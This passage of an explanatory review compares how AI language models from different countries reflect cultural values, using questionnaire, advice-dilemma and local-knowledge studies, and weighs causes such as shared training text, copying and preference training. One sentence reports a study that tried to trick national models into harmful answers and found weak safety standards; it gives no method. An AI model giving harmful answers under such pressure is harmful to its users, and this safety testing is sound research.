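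Negru and colleagues suggest two reasons why DeepSeek and Qwen differ. DeepSeek may have built its model with foreign users in mind, or the two models may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, with Qwen closer to Confucian respect for hierarchy and DeepSeek closer to socialist equality. The second idea is hard to test because either a high or a low score would count as Chinese. A choice by one company is the simpler explanation. It also fits the tests of political requests, in which Z.ai's model complied far more often than other Chinese models subject to the same law.

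Changing the prompt's language made little difference in most cases. The exceptions included GPT-4.1 on uncertainty avoidance and long-term orientation, and DeepSeek on long-term orientation and power distance. DeepSeek scored lower on power distance when prompted in Chinese (−0.43) than in English (−0.22), which moved it further from the scores of Chinese people.

### What happens when the model knows the user's country

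Luther and Brown also told the models which country to answer for. Seven of the eight then moved closer overall to the countries named, while Llama 3.1 moved further away. DeepSeek-V3's gap from China fell from 314 points to 189, still about 31 points per score. When told to answer as a French person, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tests whether national instructions change models' advice as well as their questionnaire answers. Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage or whether an eldest child should leave ageing parents for a job abroad, and put them to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test covered ten countries, with the United States as an English baseline. For the other nine, the models received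 each dilemma in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India" added, and in English with the same sentence. Two other language models graded the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

The audit shows how much one model's advice varies with the user's apparent country. It can't show whether a model's origin matters, because all three models are American. The comparison is cleanest for Nigeria, because its dilemmas were all in English. The average score fell from 4.17 without a country to about 3.8 once the user claimed to be Nigerian. For China, it fell from 3.95 when the prompt was in Mandarin to 3.50 when the user also named the country. Naming Germany moved the advice the other way, towards individualism, most clearly in English.

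Even with the country named in both versions, the language affected the advice of two models. Claude's was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English, and Gemini's was slightly more individualist, each by 0.14 points. GPT-5.4 showed no statistically reliable difference, so Jeripity Venkata concludes that it responds to the stated country and not to the language. Its difference was 0.09, though, which is not much smaller than the other two. Language can also reveal a country by itself. When users didn't name a country, advice in Hindi averaged 3.15, the lowest score of any language.

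The audit's main finding is that the models' advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the people of the countries studied, with a gap of 1.85 for Nigeria. This is less secure than the comparisons between prompts, because it depends on converting answers from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, to the same 1-to-5 scale. On attitudes to authority, the paper puts China at exactly 1 and Mexico at exactly 5. It explains that these averages lie at the ends of the survey's answer scale, but that is possible only if every respondent in a country gave the same answer. The paper also gives two different figures for India on the same survey question about women's work. The direction of the overall gap is plausible, but its size isn't reliable, and neither is the finding that Japan was the only country whose people were more individualist than the advice.

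The graders knew which country the user came from, so they may have judged identical advice differently for a Nigerian and a German. Still, the audit suggests that one global model can already give people in different countries different advice without any government asking for it. That advice reflects the model's picture of each country, which may be outdated or stereotyped.

### Whether national models serve their own countries better

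Governments that pay for a national model usually expect it to understand their country better than foreign models do. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for such projects, told a 2024 summit that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested part of that claim in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign*, a study from Seoul National University. They gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, taken from sources such as citizenship tests and school and civil service exams. One Korean question asked which of four festivals was not among the four major holidays of the Joseon dynasty. Questions like this test knowledge, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still give advice that most Koreans would find odd.

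GPT-4o got 88 percent of the Korean questions right, compared with 72 percent for HyperClovaX, made by the Korean company Naver. On the Thai questions, GPT-4o scored 73 percent, about 27 points ahead of the Thai model Typhoon. The exception was Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 85 percent and GPT-4o 82 percent. Each set had between 100 and 227 questions, so Qwen's lead was between four and eight questions.

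Local development may still be useful despite GPT-4o's wins. Typhoon is a small model that a Thai company adapted from Meta's Llama 3, so its size may explain much of the gap. HyperClovaX, a Korean model, did far better on Korean questions than China's Qwen2-72B (56 percent) and the largest model from the French company Mistral (57 percent), though GPT-4o beat all three. Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers, and report that developers of national models had often missed even basic safety standards.

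Those models date from 2024, while the regional models that Yao and colleagues tested are much newer. They compared three groups of models with their participants from the four Asian cultures. The general models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. The regional group had two Japanese models, two Korean models and one from Singapore. They made the third group by further training a Qwen model for each country, using data such as survey results and human-rated answers.

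Yao and colleagues measured how closely a model's values matched those of all the participants from a culture. As a baseline, they did the same for random subsets of the participants, some as small as a fifth of the group. Telling the models to answer as members of the culture improved the match on questionnaires, but the random subsets still matched substantially better than every group of models, including the regional and country-tuned ones. On open questions about concrete situations, the instruction did not consistently help. This is better evidence about values than an exam, and it gives no sign that building or tuning a model for a country is enough to reproduce its people's values.

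The people the models simulated varied less than real ones. In nearly all the cultures, the models were better at matching what participants thought their community expected than what participants themselves valued, and better at matching adults under 45 than older ones. For Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Indian and Malay participants than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. The models seem to have learned a culture's public image, which would also explain why naming a country shifted their advice towards its reputation.

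On one questionnaire, people's answers differed almost as much between demographic groups within a culture (0.31 on average) as between cultures (0.35). A model tuned to the Korean average might therefore suit many Koreans little better than a foreign model would.

A model's origin does, however, seem to help with local knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models in 13 languages to see whether they answer questions about a culture better in that culture's language or in English. Most models are better at English overall, which skews the raw scores, so the researchers also asked, in both languages, questions unrelated to any culture. They then subtracted the drop in performance from English to the other language on these questions, which measures weakness in the language, from the drop on the cultural ones.

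For Bengali and Greek, the models did worse in the local language by 0.95 units on general questions but by only 0.26 on cultural ones. The difference, about 0.70, is the advantage the local language gave on cultural questions after accounting for the models' weaker general performance in it. An advantage of 0.70 roughly doubles the odds of a right answer, enough to raise a model from 50 percent correct to 67 percent. The advantage appeared in 98 percent of the combinations of model and language. It was larger for models built in the region, by 0.70 for Chinese models in Chinese, 0.60 for Emirati models in Arabic and 0.30 for French models in French.

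These figures compare each model with itself, so they don't show that an Emirati model answers more questions about Arab culture correctly than GPT-5.4. They suggest that developers in a region give their models local knowledge that the models recall more easily in the local language. They also help explain a poor exam result like Typhoon's, since a model can know the material but lose marks because its Thai is weak.

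### What has divided, what has converged, and why

Models differ most clearly by country in their political answers, where Chinese law requires a difference. Their knowledge of local facts also differs somewhat by origin. For general values, such as how much weight to give to family, authority or personal freedom, the tests show no reliable national divide. Models from different companies in the same country differ at least as much as models from different countries, and most fall within a narrow range. *Do LLMs Have Values?*, a study of 106 models, found the same clustering. The models' values have converged, but not toward those of the people who use them.

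Shared training text is the most common explanation. Luther and Brown attribute the American scores to it, and Chae and colleagues note that English made up roughly 92 to 95 percent of the training text for GPT-3 and Llama 3. Jeripity Venkata adds that English advice writing, such as self-help books and relationship forums, is heavily individualist. Training in another language may not remove the bias. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Naous and colleagues that models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases.

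But training text alone doesn't explain Luther and Brown's results. Llama 3.1 belongs to a family trained mostly on English, yet it came out closest to Iran, while DeepSeek-V3.1 came out closest to the United States. Luther and Brown didn't examine any training data, so their conclusion about its role is an inference. Either the questionnaire is too noisy to place a model near any country, or something after the initial training matters more than the text.

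Copying between models could be that something. Developers copy in at least three ways:

- They train on another model's answers, which moved a Chinese model and an American one the same way in the experiment by Bhatia and colleagues.
- They start from someone else's open-weight model. Typhoon is built on Llama. In the newer regional group, the Singaporean model is built on Qwen and one of the Japanese models on an open model from OpenAI.
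- They use models to write training examples about a culture. Yao and colleagues warn that such examples carry over the writing model's own gaps and stereotypes.

Each of these would make models from different countries more alike, but nobody has measured how much of DeepSeek's resemblance to American models comes from copying.

Developers also train models on which answers people prefer, and this may favour the same kind of answer everywhere. Yao and colleagues examined 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects in which people had explained their preferences. People mentioned helpfulness in 56 percent of these conversations, facts in 30 percent and agreement with their values in only 11 percent. If users in Seoul and Chicago both prefer the more helpful answer, training on their choices will teach a model little about how their values differ.

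Researchers could separate these explanations by testing Chinese and American models before and after post-training. Shared text is the likelier cause if the models already resemble each other before post-training, while copying and preferences are likelier if the resemblance appears during it. The experiment by Bhatia and colleagues points to post-training, but it used small models.

Whether the convergence comes from training text or post-training affects how long it will last. Post-training is cheap enough that a government could pay to redo it, but replacing most of the world's training text isn't feasible. China has shown that a state can get models' answers changed on particular political subjects, but those subjects could be listed and tested for. A country's general values are harder to specify because its citizens disagree about them, and the country-tuned models still fell short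 of a random sample of real people.
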